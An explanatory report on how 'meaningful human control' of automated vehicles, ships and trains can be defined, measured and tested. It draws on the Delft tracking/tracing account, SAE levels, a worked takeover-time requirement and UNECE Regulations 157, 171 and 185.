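# Meaningful human control of automated vehicles, ships and trains: how to specify it and check it

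## Meaningful human control and large moving machines

Meaningful human control is the requirement that people stay in control of an automated machine, and answerable for what it does, even when nobody is operating it by hand. The idea comes from arms control and has since spread to surgical robots, hiring software and especially road vehicles, where people have long assumed that whoever sits behind the wheel is in charge. Once software does the steering, somebody has to define what being in charge means, and manufacturers want a definition they can build to and test against.

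### From weapons to vehicles

Article 36, a non-governmental organisation that works on harm from weapons, first used the phrase in *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper on British policy. Ministers had told Parliament that weapons would always remain under human control. Yet a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note called it "only a small technical step" to let an unmanned aircraft fire based on data from its own sensors, and held that this could be legal. Article 36 objected that requiring only "human control" excluded very little, since a person always sets some parameters of a mission. It added "meaningful" to exclude more. It asked that, for each individual attack, the people responsible have adequate information about the target and the likely effects, an operator start the attack by a positive action, and those who assess the information and carry out the attack be accountable for the outcome.

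By May 2014 the phrase "meaningful human control" had become a major theme of United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, warned that without a definition it risked being a "pleasant-sounding catchphrase". In their version, operators make informed, conscious decisions, with enough information to judge whether the action is lawful. Designers must also build and test the weapon for effective control, and operators must be properly trained. These last requirements matter most for transport, because they make testing and training part of control, long before anything moves. Horowitz and Scharre also count a fighter pilot who fires at an enemy beyond visual range as having meaningful control, even though the pilot relies entirely on sensors and processors and computers guide the missile.

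(Some of the transport literature gives the date as 2015, for instance Calvert, Johnsen and George, in *Automated Vehicles*. That was the year of a well-known open letter against autonomous weapons, and the phrase was by then two years old.)

Article 36's demand for a positive action has no good counterpart on the road. An attack is a single event that somebody starts, whereas driving is a continuous stream of small corrections to steering and speed, in which any harm is a by-product. Requiring a person to approve each correction would eliminate the automation, so vehicles needed a more general account of control.

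### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, the Delft University of Technology philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) based their account of meaningful human control on a theory of moral responsibility by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On that theory, a person controls an action if the mental process behind it would respond to good reasons for acting otherwise and is the person's own. Someone acting from a phobia fails the first requirement, and someone who has been brainwashed fails the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treated the machine as part of the process by which people act, and turned the two requirements into two conditions on the machine and the people around it.

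Imagine a car with an automated driving system on a street that passes a primary school.

*Tracking* is the condition that the car's behaviour follows the relevant reasons of the relevant people. Here these include keeping children from harm, the speed limit, and the passenger's wish to arrive on time. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, compare the relation to a thermometer, in which the mercury moves with the temperature and not with the humidity. The test for tracking is how the car would behave if circumstances were different, an idea that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrowed from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. The car would slow down for children if they were at the kerb, and would not slow on their account if there were none. Good results alone do not show that a system is tracking the right reasons. The 2018 paper gives the example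 of an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without error but turned out to be detecting snow in the background. Similarly, a car on the school street might slow for the bright vest of a crossing guard rather than for the children. It would pass every test run with a guard present but fail when the guard was absent.

The definition requires the reasons to be human but does not specify whose they must be. A car that obeys the speed limit when its passenger is late is still tracking human reasons, because the limit reflects legislators' reasons. The car does not have to respond perfectly, but somebody has to set a threshold for how reliably it must respond, and the threshold can differ between settings.

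*Tracing* is the condition that the car's behaviour leads back to at least one person who understands what the car can do and what effects it may have, and who also understands that other people may rightly hold them responsible for its behaviour. Suppose an engineer knows that the car's sensors miss small children in low sun, but thinks that only the driver is responsible for what happens on the street. The driver accepts the responsibility but believes the car detects everything. Tracing fails here because neither person has both kinds of understanding, and the result is what philosophers call a responsibility gap.

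Tracing can also lead to an earlier decision. A drunk driver may be incapable of control at the moment of the crash and still be responsible, because he chose to drink knowing that he would drive. In the same way, responsibility for the crash outside the school could trace back to a manager who approved the car for that street months earlier.

Later summaries loosen this condition. Calvert and colleagues describe tracing as the requirement that someone directly or indirectly oversees the vehicle and is responsible for its behaviour. A company could meet that requirement with an organisation chart, but this would not satisfy the 2018 wording, because naming someone on a chart does not establish that they understand the sensors. The stricter 2018 wording is therefore more useful for writing a specification.

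A machine can meet both conditions and still be used wrongly. If an owner knows that a car cannot detect cyclists but sends it down a cycle route to save time, the car is following its owner's reasons and the owner knows who will be blamed. The car is therefore under meaningful human control, but the owner is still guilty of putting cyclists at risk.

### Why a hand on the wheel does not settle the matter

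People usually think of control as a person operating the machine, and road law developed around that idea. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* (Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues, 2022) points out that the international road traffic conventions of 1949 and 1968 treat control as an operator's ability to steer the machine directly. On the Delft account, that ability is neither sufficient nor necessary for meaningful human control.

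Having a person at the wheel is not sufficient for meaningful human control. Somebody may have tampered with the brakes. The car may not warn the driver that it can no longer detect the lane. After watching the car steer faultlessly for an hour, the driver may no longer be able to respond properly when it errs. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mention the driver who died in 2016, with the automation switched on, after the car mistook a large white truck for part of the sky. A driver can be blamed for something they had no real ability to control, a position the researcher Madeleine Elish named the "moral crumple zone".

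Meaningful human control does not require a person at the wheel, because people can exercise control from a distance and in advance. For example, if a shuttle cannot deal safely with pedestrians, the road authority can give it a separate lane that pedestrians cannot enter. The shuttle may then be under meaningful control without a driver, because the road layout protects pedestrians, which is the human reason that matters here.

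People disagree about how far in advance, and from how far away, a human can exercise meaningful control. The same dispute has already arisen over autonomous weapons. Peter Asaro and others hold that a human operator must make a decision close to the time of each attack. Mark Roorda has argued that no operator need be involved at that stage if commanders have followed a proper targeting procedure beforehand. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that control can be exercised early and from far away, but doubt that existing procedures are enough, since a commander may follow every step and still misjudge what the weapon can do. Similarly, a fleet operator may have every required form signed and still misjudge what its machines can do.

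### What makes the control of a vehicle safety-critical

A function is safety-critical if its failure can kill, injure or do serious damage. Driving qualifies first of all through plain physics. A moving body carries kinetic energy equal to half its mass times the square of its speed:

E = ½mv²

A car of 1.5 tonnes at 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second) carries about 145 kJ of kinetic energy, roughly what it would gain by falling ten metres. A truck of 40 tonnes at 80 km/h (22.2 metres per second) carries about 9.9 MJ, or about 68 times as much. The truck has 26.7 times the mass and 1.6 times the speed. Because kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, the difference in speed contributes a factor of 2.56.

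A car and a truck are both so much heavier than a pedestrian that the injury depends largely on the speed at impact. The difference between the two vehicles therefore matters less for a pedestrian than the ratio suggests. The truck's extra energy matters more when the truck hits a queue of cars or a bridge pier, and when it brakes, because the brakes must turn all of its energy into heat.

People in a vehicle's path have usually not agreed to its use. Passengers and buyers choose automated cars, but Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues note that pedestrians on the pavement become part of the system's operation without choosing to. The reasons a vehicle has to track therefore cannot be only its owner's.

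The harm from an error also cannot be undone. A vehicle maker can send out an update after a crash, as most software firms can after a failure, and the update may well protect the next person, but it does not help the person the car hit. Control therefore has to work beforehand or within the few seconds in which a person could still act. For this reason Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven insist that tracing is meant to guarantee that there are people able and motivated to prevent the harm, and not only to find somebody to blame.

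### The vocabulary of automated driving

Engineers and regulators describe road automation with a scale from SAE International, formerly the Society of Automotive Engineers. Its standard J3016, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), sorts systems by who performs the *dynamic driving task*, meaning the moment-to-moment work of steering, controlling speed, and watching and responding to the road. The reseller Nimonik lists this edition for September 2026. The table paraphrases the standard's short descriptions and takes the names of levels 1 to 5 from the joint text of SAE and the International Organization for Standardization, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*.

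| Level | Name | Who does what |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | The driver does all the driving |
| 1 | Driver assistance | The system supports steering or speed; the driver supervises continually and intervenes when needed |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | The system supports steering and speed together; the driver supervises continually and intervenes when needed |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | The system drives under defined conditions; a person must drive after an alert or an evident vehicle malfunction |
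| 4 | High driving automation | The system drives under defined conditions; no person need drive to mitigate risk |
| 5 | Full driving automation | The system drives under all conditions in which humans can drive |

SAE International warns that the short descriptions of the levels are not the full definitions, which assign detailed roles to the user, the driving automation system and the rest of the vehicle. A person's role is what they are meant to do under the system's design, whether or not they do it. A driver who stops watching the road with adaptive cruise control on is therefore still the driver, but is neglecting that role. A level applies to the feature in use at a given moment, so the same car can be at level 2 on the motorway and level 0 in town. Automatic emergency braking does not count towards a level because it intervenes only momentarily. The standard defines terms and does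 not set safety requirements, so a high level does not show that a car is safe.

Levels 1 and 2 are commonly called driver assistance, and only levels 3 to 5 are called automated driving systems. Most systems on the road are driver assistance. In China, level 2 systems had reached 70.5 percent penetration in passenger vehicles, according to industry ministry data from July 2026 in Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety*.

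Level 3 causes the most confusion. The person need not supervise the car but must resume control when it sends a *takeover request*. SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021) listed a clearer line between levels 3 and 4 among the chief changes of the previous edition. Specialists still blur the line between levels 2 and 3. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues call a car "conditionally automated" although its driver must supervise constantly, which is level 2 in SAE's terms. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) labels level 3 "supervised autonomy". A specification that copied either phrase would leave the person in the driver's seat unsure whether they may look away.

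The "defined conditions" of levels 3 and 4, called the *operational design domain*, are the roads, speeds, weather and light for which the maker designed the system. If a model's sensors work poorly at dusk, the maker can restrict it to daylight, which turns a human reason (do not injure people) into a limit that engineers can check. When a vehicle cannot continue, because it has left this domain or something has broken, it needs a *minimal risk condition*, a stable state that keeps the danger low. This is often a stop, though stopping in some places, such as the middle lane of a motorway, is dangerous. A level 4 vehicle must be able to reach a minimal risk condition unaided.

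People can also help from a distance in two easily confused ways. In *remote assistance*, a person gives the vehicle information or advice while it keeps driving itself. Calvert and colleagues describe a car that is stuck behind double-parked vehicles and will not cross the solid centre line until a traffic centre gives permission. In *remote driving*, the person would steer the car around the obstacle and work the brakes and accelerator. A remote driver, much like someone in the driver's seat, has *proximal control*, which is control close to the moment of operation, but depends on the video link to exercise it. Designers and regulators have *distal control*, which is further from that moment.

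### Ships, trains and aircraft

These terms come from road vehicles and fit other machines less well. A 400-tonne passenger train at 160 km/h carries about 395 MJ of kinetic energy, forty times as much as the truck, and it cannot swerve. A loaded freight train can need more than a kilometre to stop, and a large tanker can need several, so a person who reacts only on seeing an obstacle is often too late. An aircraft cannot stop in flight, so it has to land to reach anything like a minimal risk condition.

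Traffic is different too. Signalling keeps trains apart and controllers separate airliners, while ships mostly use shared rules to decide who gives way, often with many minutes to do so. Trains, airliners and ships don't normally have to deal with a child running out from between parked cars.

The biggest difference may be in training. Airline pilots qualify on a particular type of aircraft and return to the simulator regularly, ships' officers hold certificates for their rank, and train drivers learn their routes. Even remote assistants for level 4 and 5 vehicles now have a voluntary industry baseline for training and qualification, published in August by the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC, 2026). A car driver typically passes one test, perhaps decades before the car was built. Santoni de Sio and colleagues reported on a discussion with eleven Dutch driving examiners, and one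 of the main findings was that nobody is, or feels, responsible for making sure that drivers understand the assistance functions in the cars they buy.

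## Why industry asks for an operational definition

Roff and Moyes (2021) explain that participants in the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons left the particulars of meaningful human control open to encourage conversation and agreement. But *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (2022), a review of official statements, policy papers and academic work on weapons from 2013 to 2021, concluded that the phrase was of limited use for policy or lawmaking because its content was unclear.

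Car designers need an *operational definition* of meaningful human control, which specifies what to measure, how to measure it and what result counts as a pass. Calvert compared how the concept has developed in different fields. In defence it has stalled, and other concepts have gained ground. In surgery the robot follows the surgeon's movements, so the surgeon is plainly in charge, and nobody has yet developed a framework for applying the concept. He found that in transport people apply it where they see the automated control of large moving objects as safety-critical, and that industrial stakeholders in automated vehicles are demanding more operational descriptions.

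### How well documented the demand is

Calvert cites no source for the statement about industry and reports no survey of companies. He consulted experts in ethics, philosophy and autonomous systems, but asked them which related concepts to compare, not what manufacturers want.

The closest thing to direct evidence is a workshop at Delft, which Calvert and Zgonnikov (2025) describe in *A lack of meaningful human control for automated vehicles*. They brought together 11 invited experts from universities, applied research institutes, companies and government agencies. The day began with a presentation on meaningful human control and why it matters. The participants then discussed in small groups where control is lacking and what their own organisations could do about it, while note-takers wrote down what they said. (The paper dates the workshop to June 2025, which must be a slip, because the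 journal received the manuscript in November 2024.)

Many of the points the participants agreed on would make an engineer want firmer wording. They said that existing rules are vague and that regulators interpret them differently. They found no clear legal guidance on how to build meaningful human control into a vehicle or how to assess it. They also thought the division of responsibility between driver and automation was unclear, which makes it hard to determine who was at fault after a crash. It also makes crashes more likely, because the driver may expect the automation to handle a situation that it is designed to leave to the driver.

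The participants considered it unrealistic to expect drivers to step in when necessary, because drivers often misunderstand what the car can do and sometimes do not know which mode it is in. They also blamed manufacturers for overstating what their systems can do and for rushing them to market, particularly in China and the United States. As a remedy, they wanted continuing safety certification that would cover software updates as well as the original vehicle. They noted that authorities in many countries are already writing certification requirements, but nobody has settled how an automated vehicle should behave, so there is little to certify it against.

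Eleven participants are too few to represent an industry. The paper does not break the group down by sector, so readers cannot tell whether the complaint about vague rules came from a carmaker or a professor. The organisers chose the participants and began by telling them that meaningful human control was important. There was general consensus on every point but no ranking, so the results do not show how much priority any manufacturer would give a definition. Calvert and Zgonnikov also acknowledge that people can recognise all these problems without thinking about meaningful human control. The companies that took part may simply have wanted clear rules, whether or not those rules used the concept.

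Companies' responses to regulators' consultations would be better evidence. The Law Commissions in the United Kingdom, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration in the United States and the United Nations working groups on vehicle regulations have all given manufacturers a chance to comment on draft rules for automated driving. One could count how many companies ask for a definition in those responses, and record what they want defined. Some might prefer not to have a definition, since a vague rule is harder to break. Companies have, for instance, refused to disclose how often remote staff help their driverless cars.

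### A definition from the oil and gas industry

The oil and gas industry is a clearer case of companies asking for help. According to *MAS*, a project description from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, the industry in Norway and Canada initiated the SINTEF-led project because it saw a need to attend to safety and human involvement as it automated its operations and moved them to remote control rooms. The oil companies Aker BP, Equinor and Vår Energi sit on the steering group. The project also draws on automated cars, buses, metros, ships and aircraft.

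For *Mind the gap between automation and meaningful human control, through standards*, Johnsen (2021) interviewed industry experts and users of automated drilling equipment, and discussed standards with specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with machines and organisations. He concluded that standards were critical for automation to support meaningful human control, and that both regulators and industry needed to supply them.

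This does not independently confirm Calvert's claim, because Delft University of Technology is a partner in the Norwegian project and Johnsen and Calvert have written together. The project description also suggests that industry's enthusiasm may be limited. SINTEF lists the difficulty of getting companies to adopt new standards and engineers' reluctance to embrace human factors among the main risks to the project. *Meaningful human control in digitalization, automation/AI, and remote oversight* (Johnsen and Park, 2025) cites research from 2015 in which regulation had a permanent effect on companies' willingness to consider human issues. If so, some of the demand for definitions comes from regulation.

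SINTEF's original definition described control as the whole system's ability to give operators the information, knowledge and possibilities they need to run the operation safely in all conditions, including unanticipated failures. No one can test for all conditions, and Johnsen and Park drop that phrase. Under their definition, a system made up of people, technology and organisation is under meaningful human control if humans can control it to avoid accidents that affect health, safety, security or the environment, given human abilities and limits.

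That is still not operational, since it contains nothing to measure. But Johnsen and Park attach practical questions to it, which an auditor can answer from documents. Did the designers analyse the safety-critical tasks before they laid out the screens? Did they follow a recognised standard for alarms? Did they test the system with users, including in unusual conditions? The key results on SINTEF's *MAS* project page include an updated version of CRIOP, a method for checking control rooms that combines checklists with accident scenarios. The Norwegian oil industry has used CRIOP since 2003.

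A few of the criteria include numbers. EEMUA 191, an industrial guideline on alarms, sets a limit of six high-priority alarms an hour for an operator, from which Johnsen and Park derive ten minutes per alarm. Their example of the shortest realistic time is US Airways flight 1549, whose pilots took about two minutes to decide what to do after birds had knocked out both engines. These figures are weak evidence of how quickly people react, because the first is derived from a workload limit and the second comes from a single, very experienced crew. Neither is useful on a motorway, where a car at 100 km/h covers 3.3 kilometres in two minutes, and Johnsen and Park themselves note that driving is a more structured task. Still, an inspector can check a limit on alarms. When the Norwegian regulator audited alarms offshore in 2021 and 2022, only one installation received no remarks.

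The definition also leaves out tracing, so a control room could meet it even if every operator believed that somebody else was responsible. Johnsen and Park discuss responsibility elsewhere, mainly as an operating company's duty to oversee its contractors. A vehicle specification that used only the definition would omit that too.

### What each party needs

An engineering requirement needs a quantity, a threshold and a test. For brakes, the quantity is the stopping distance, the threshold is a number of metres, and the test fixes the speed, load and road surface. If a requirement says only that the driver must have meaningful control, the engineer has nothing to measure. With a quantity but no threshold, she might cut the time a driver needs to take over from nine seconds to eight and still not know whether that is fast enough. Without a specified test, one team will stop the clock when the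 driver touches the wheel and another when the car is safely in the next lane, and both will report the result as "takeover time".

An approval authority needs a pass mark that is the same for every applicant. Otherwise the outcome depends on which official reads the file, which is roughly what the workshop participants complained about. Some vehicle rules already set such limits. A pass mark also lets the authority have the same test repeated if the manufacturer changes the software after approval, which would not be possible if an official had simply judged control to be "adequate".

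Manufacturers and insurers mostly care about where one party's duty ends and another's begins. Suppose a car issues a takeover request and hits a stationary van six seconds later. If the driver's duty to drive starts with the request, the crash is probably the driver's fault. If the driver has ten seconds to respond, the car was still responsible for driving when it hit the van. Until they know which rule applies, insurers can't price a policy for either party, and manufacturers can't decide how early the car must warn the driver. The workshop participants cautioned that assigning liability on paper does not settle who was really responsible, because a clear rule can still be unfair, for example if it gives drivers only one second to respond.

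### Turning "the driver must be able to intervene" into a test

Almost any automated car would satisfy the requirement that "the driver must be able to intervene", since the driver can always grab the wheel. To make the requirement testable, somebody has to specify which driver must do what, in what situation, and how fast. The figures below are invented to show the method.

Imagine a level 3 car on a motorway at 100 km/h, or 27.8 metres per second. The driver is watching a film on the car's screen, as the manufacturer allows. The sensors can detect a closed lane 400 metres ahead, and at that point the car sends a takeover request. If the driver does nothing, the car has to stop by itself before the closure. Braking at a moderate 3 metres per second squared, it needs

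v² / 2a = 27.8² / (2 × 3) ≈ 129 metres.

It can therefore travel at full speed for 400 − 129 = 271 metres, or 9.8 seconds, before it must start to brake. That is the longest the car can wait for its driver. A cautious engineer might set the limit at 8 seconds, which leaves 49 metres to spare.

Next, the engineer has to define what counts as intervening. A hand on the wheel is easy to record but is weak evidence of intervention. A better criterion is that the driver has looked at the road, taken the wheel, and begun to brake or change lanes without first drifting out of the lane.

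She also has to decide how many drivers must succeed. Suppose the answer is at least 95 percent. A test with ten drivers who all succeed does not show this. If the true success rate were only 95 percent, ten out of ten would still succeed 60 percent of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). The chance that every driver succeeds falls below 5 percent only with 59 drivers, because 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048. To demonstrate 99 percent in the same way takes 299 drivers. The requirement might then read:

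> When the car is travelling at 100 km/h and sends a takeover request for a closed lane, at least 95 percent of licensed drivers who have been watching a film shall look at the road, take the wheel and begin to brake or change lanes within 8 seconds, without unintentionally leaving their lane. The manufacturer shall demonstrate this by testing 59 drivers who resemble the car's buyers in age and experience, with no failures. If a driver has not responded after 8 seconds, the car shall stop before the closure.

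The last sentence matters as much as the rest because a success rate of 95 percent permits 50 failures in every 1,000 requests, and the car has to handle those without human help.

The requirement also constrains the design. If fog cuts the detection distance to 300 metres, the car can wait only 6.2 seconds at 100 km/h, and the 8-second limit no longer works. At 80 km/h it can wait 9.8 seconds, which is enough. The manufacturer can therefore make the car slow down in fog, fit better sensors or exclude fog from the operational design domain, a choice that "the driver must be able to intervene" would not have prompted.

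The test does not cover whether drivers know that the duty is theirs, so that needs a separate requirement. For example, the manufacturer could interrupt drivers at random moments and ask whether the car or the person is driving, and a minimum share of answers would have to be correct. This would detect the confusion about modes that worried the workshop participants, and it is cheap to run.

### What loose wording costs at level 3

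The wording is easy to get wrong, even in the workshop paper itself. Calvert and Zgonnikov describe a level 3 car as one that drives itself under specific conditions "if supervised by a human", who must stay vigilant and be ready to take over at all times. The SAE standard requires that person only to respond to an alert or an evident malfunction, not to supervise.

In the worked example, a tester who followed the workshop paper would have the 59 drivers watch the road. They would probably respond sooner than people absorbed in a film, so the car might pass. Its owners would then watch films, as the manufacturer allows, and some would respond too late. The same wording could also decide a court case. If a level 3 car runs into a van without sending a request, the driver is at fault only if they were supposed to supervise the car rather than just respond to requests.

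The wording also weakens the workshop participants' conclusion that it is unrealistic to expect a level 3 driver to intervene "if necessary". If this means noticing a danger that the car has missed, they may well be right, but the standard does not require drivers to do that. If it means responding to a request, whether it is realistic depends on how much warning the driver gets, which can differ between cars. The paper does not distinguish between the two meanings, so its finding is only weak evidence against level 3 as SAE defines it.

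### Objections to a measurable definition

A machine may meet the numerical requirement even as people lose control of it. Johnsen and Park recount two accidents at sea, involving the supply ship *Sjøborg* and the cruise ship *Viking Sky*. On both ships, the crew did not understand or did not resolve several alarms, and the situation got worse until systems shut off power or propulsion when the ship badly needed it. Both ships would have met a requirement to warn the crew. A driver could similarly meet the 8-second limit by stamping on the brake in fright, without knowing why the car had alerted them.

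Part of the reply is to measure something closer to what matters, such as whether the crew could say what was wrong, to vary the tests so that nobody can design for one of them, and to treat the number as provisional. Calvert expects designers and regulators to keep changing a system, or the role of the people in it, when evaluation shows that control is poor. This doesn't fully solve the problem because no test programme contains every situation, which is a reason to keep the broad concept in the specification next to the number. If the number were the whole definition, an investigator could not conclude that a car had passed every test and was still not under meaningful human control.

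A different objection is that "meaningful human control" means too many things for one definition. Philosophers have pointed out that each word allows several readings. "Meaningful" can describe the human, so that only a qualified person counts, or the control, so that a button does not count if nobody has time to press it. The human might be the designer, the driver, the government or a pedestrian who used to make eye contact with the driver before crossing. The control might be over the steering, the software's training data or which roads the car may use.

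All of this is true, and the 8-second requirement covers only a small part of it. A car could pass and still give a pedestrian no sign that it had detected her. A second requirement would help her, for instance that a given share of people waiting at a crossing can tell whether the car is going to stop, but leaving "meaningful human control" undefined would not. The drawback is that the list of requirements grows, and somebody has to decide where to end it. The danger is calling the result "meaningful human control" without saying whose control it covers.

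The engineer Mary Cummings goes further and doubts that human control is the right requirement. According to Calvert, she argued in 2019, writing about weapons, that people make mistakes when they work with automation and that automated systems already outperform them at various tasks. She therefore favored certifying that a system performs well enough to take over a task, rather than requiring a human who makes the result worse. In 2021, Skeete proposed a two-step version in which a senior person makes the strategic decision and a system certified to outperform humans carries it out. The argument also applies to cars. If a car brakes more reliably than its driver, a rule that lets the driver override the brakes could cause deaths.

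Calvert replies that certification is itself a form of human control. The certifier is a person with a role in the system who exercises control from a distance, and the machine still has to follow human reasons. He thinks Cummings was criticising an older version of the concept that considered only the operator. This is convincing up to a point, but if any certificate counted as human control, the requirement would exclude very little. Article 36 made the same complaint about plain "human control". The reply works only if the certifier meets the tracing condition, which an official who approves a file without scrutiny does not meet.

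Certification would also require an operational definition. Calvert acknowledges that it gives a clearer basis for legal accountability, but he also reports two problems that Skeete did not resolve. There is no agreement on how well a system must perform to be certified, and engineers have no established method of testing both for a system doing what it should not and for it failing to do what it should. Cummings's certifier would need a quantity, a threshold and a test for the machine, just as the engineer in the example needed them for the driver.

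## What the rules for road, sea and rail already require

Regulators have already written requirements of this kind for some machines, and a reader can check whether each one specifies a quantity, a threshold and a test. The most precise come from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), whose World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations writes technical rules for cars and trucks. A manufacturer submits a vehicle type to a national approval authority, and countries that apply a regulation accept one another's approvals under it. These regulations bind the manufacturer, while national traffic law sets the duties of the person in the driver's seat, so anyone who specifies that person's role needs both.

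### Automated lane keeping and the ten-second rule

UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping systems, level 3 systems for motorways. It has applied since 22 January 2021, and the treaty record lists 57 parties (United Nations, 2020). The original text allowed speeds of up to 60 km/h (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R157*, 2021). A revision in force since 4 January 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h and allowed lane changes (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R157*, 2022).

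The driver may look away from the road but must remain available. The car continuously checks for signs of this, such as blinking, deliberate head movements or use of the controls, and needs at least two kinds of sign from the last 30 seconds. Otherwise it warns the driver, and if the warning continues for 15 seconds, it sends a takeover request (a "transition demand" in the regulation). It also sends one if the driver unbuckles the seat belt or leaves the seat.

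When the request begins, the car switches off whatever the driver was watching on its built-in screens, which UNECE requires to prevent misuse. Within four seconds, the request must become more insistent and include something the driver can feel, such as a vibrating seat. The car keeps driving throughout. If the driver does not respond, the car begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre", slowing to a stop with its hazard lights on and normally braking at no more than 4 metres per second squared. The manoeuvre may not begin until at least ten seconds after the request started, unless the car or the system has a severe failure.

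The regulation also defines what counts as taking over. During a takeover request, putting a hand on the wheel switches the system off only if the car also confirms, from the driver's gaze or head movement, that the driver is attentive. This is close to the criterion in the worked example.

For an event known in advance, such as reaching the motorway exit where the operational design domain ends, the car must send the request early enough to stop before that point. At 130 km/h (36.1 metres per second), it covers 361 metres in ten seconds and needs another 163 metres to stop when braking at 4 metres per second squared, so it must send the request at least 524 metres ahead.

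The invented car in the worked example would fail this regulation because it waited only 8 seconds. If it waited 10 seconds at 100 km/h and then braked at the example's 3 metres per second squared, it would need 407 metres to stop and would run 7 metres into the closed lane. If it braked at 4 metres per second squared, it would need 374 metres and stop in time.

Under the regulation, the car must keep driving for at least ten seconds, but there is no requirement that 95 percent of drivers, or any other share, take over safely in that time. The approval tests check that the car sends its signals, monitors the driver and stops as it should. They do not require the manufacturer to test a sample of ordinary drivers who have been watching a film. A car can therefore be approved without evidence that ten seconds is enough for such drivers.

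The regulation is more exact about the machine. The car must keep a minimum distance from the vehicle in front, which the copy of the text on the legal database Lexploria gives as

d = v × t,

where v is the car's speed and t is a time gap that the regulation sets for each speed. At 60 km/h the gap is 1.6 seconds, which gives 26.7 metres. In the terms of the Delft account, the authority can measure how well the car tracks one human reason, the wish not to run into the car ahead. It has no comparable measurement for the driver's understanding of their own role, which tracing requires.

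### Driver assistance: hands, eyes and warnings

At level 2 the driver has to supervise all the time, so regulators need a way to check that the driver is doing so. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), in force since 22 September 2024, applies to systems that control both steering and speed while the driver remains responsible. The car must monitor the driver's hands and eyes, and above 10 km/h it must issue warnings on a fixed schedule. The times below are the latest allowed.

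| Time since the driver disengaged | Eyes off the road | Hands off the wheel |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | Request to look at the road | Request to hold the wheel |
| 8 seconds | Stronger request, with sound or vibration | |
| 13 seconds | Alert to take direct control | |
| 15 seconds | | Stronger request, with sound or vibration |
| 18 seconds | Car starts to bring itself to a stop | |
| 25 seconds | | Car starts to bring itself to a stop |

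If the car can confirm that the driver is watching the road, it may delay the first hands-on request by up to 5 seconds, which moves the times in the right-hand column to 10, 20 and 30 seconds. At 100 km/h, a car can travel 139 metres before it must prompt an inattentive driver to look up, and 500 metres before it must begin to stop by itself.

The regulation also requires that the driver be able to switch the system off at any time. The force needed to override the steering may not exceed 50 newtons, roughly the force needed to lift a 5 kg bag. If the driver brakes harder than the system, its speed control is overridden and stays off until the driver restores it. If the car starts an emergency stop more than once because the driver is not engaged, the manufacturer must have a way to keep the system off for the rest of the journey.

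An inspector can check all of this with a stopwatch and a force gauge. But hand and eye positions are only indirect measures of attention, and UNECE concedes in the introduction that these systems cannot directly assess "cognitive disengagement". A driver who watches the road while thinking about a meeting passes. The formal definition of "driver disengagement" has the same limit. It means the system's own determination that the driver is currently unable to supervise and intervene, so a driver who has stopped paying attention does not count as disengaged if the camera does not detect it.

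The regulation also leaves drivers some room to trick the camera. A glance back at the road can count as renewed attention after as little as 200 milliseconds, although the regulation requires a longer glance where the situation calls for it. A driver could in principle read a phone for 4.9 seconds, look up briefly and start again. Manufacturers must have a strategy against repeated short glances away, but they design it themselves, and the regulation sets no limit on the number of glances.

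The regulation distinguishes between what a system "shall" do, what it "shall aim to" do and what it "shall be designed to" do, a distinction that other specifications could usefully copy. The plain "shall" marks requirements that the car must meet in every relevant test. "Aim to" covers results that circumstances can prevent, such as avoiding a collision. An authority checks "designed to" requirements mainly by examining the design. Keeping the driver engaged is a "designed to" requirement, although the warning times that support it are plain "shall" requirements. Keeping the car controllable is also a "designed to" requirement. The design must take the driver's reaction time into account, but the regulation does not specify how long that is.

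UNECE also admits that neither the regulation nor the authority can guarantee that drivers read and understand the instructions. It requires manufacturers to provide clear information free of charge and forbids them to mislead customers about the level of automation. These rules address the Delft workshop's complaint about overstated claims. They do less to address the Dutch examiners' worry about drivers' understanding, because the manufacturer's duty ends once it supplies the information.

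The rules for driver assistance are also changing quickly. The United Nations (2025) notified governments of amendments to Regulation 171. The European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety organisation, reported in *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules opens door* (2026) that in January 2026 a UNECE working party endorsed rules that let a car begin manoeuvres such as overtaking without the driver's explicit confirmation. Drivers could take their hands off the wheel on motorways but not elsewhere. The council called the technology risky.

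A further proposal of April 2026, which GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists as under review that May, would let cars withhold the hands-on request on "highway-like" roads at up to 130 km/h. When the driver's hands are off the wheel, an authority loses the measurement that best indicates readiness to steer and has to rely on the camera alone. An approval file therefore needs to state which version of Regulation 171 it refers to, since the table above describes the original one.

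### A regulation for every automated driving system

Regulation 157 covers only one function on one kind of road. On 24 June 2026 the World Forum adopted a much broader regulation on automated driving systems, which Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes as the first international regulation for fully driverless systems. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), it became Regulation 185 in the final changes and applies to cars, buses, trucks and some light vehicles.

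Governments have six months after notification to object to a new UN regulation, so Regulation 185 could not yet be in force in early October 2026. The World Forum also adopted a parallel Global Technical Regulation, intended for countries such as the United States that do not use the UNECE approval system. That regulation does not bind manufacturers until a country writes it into its own law.

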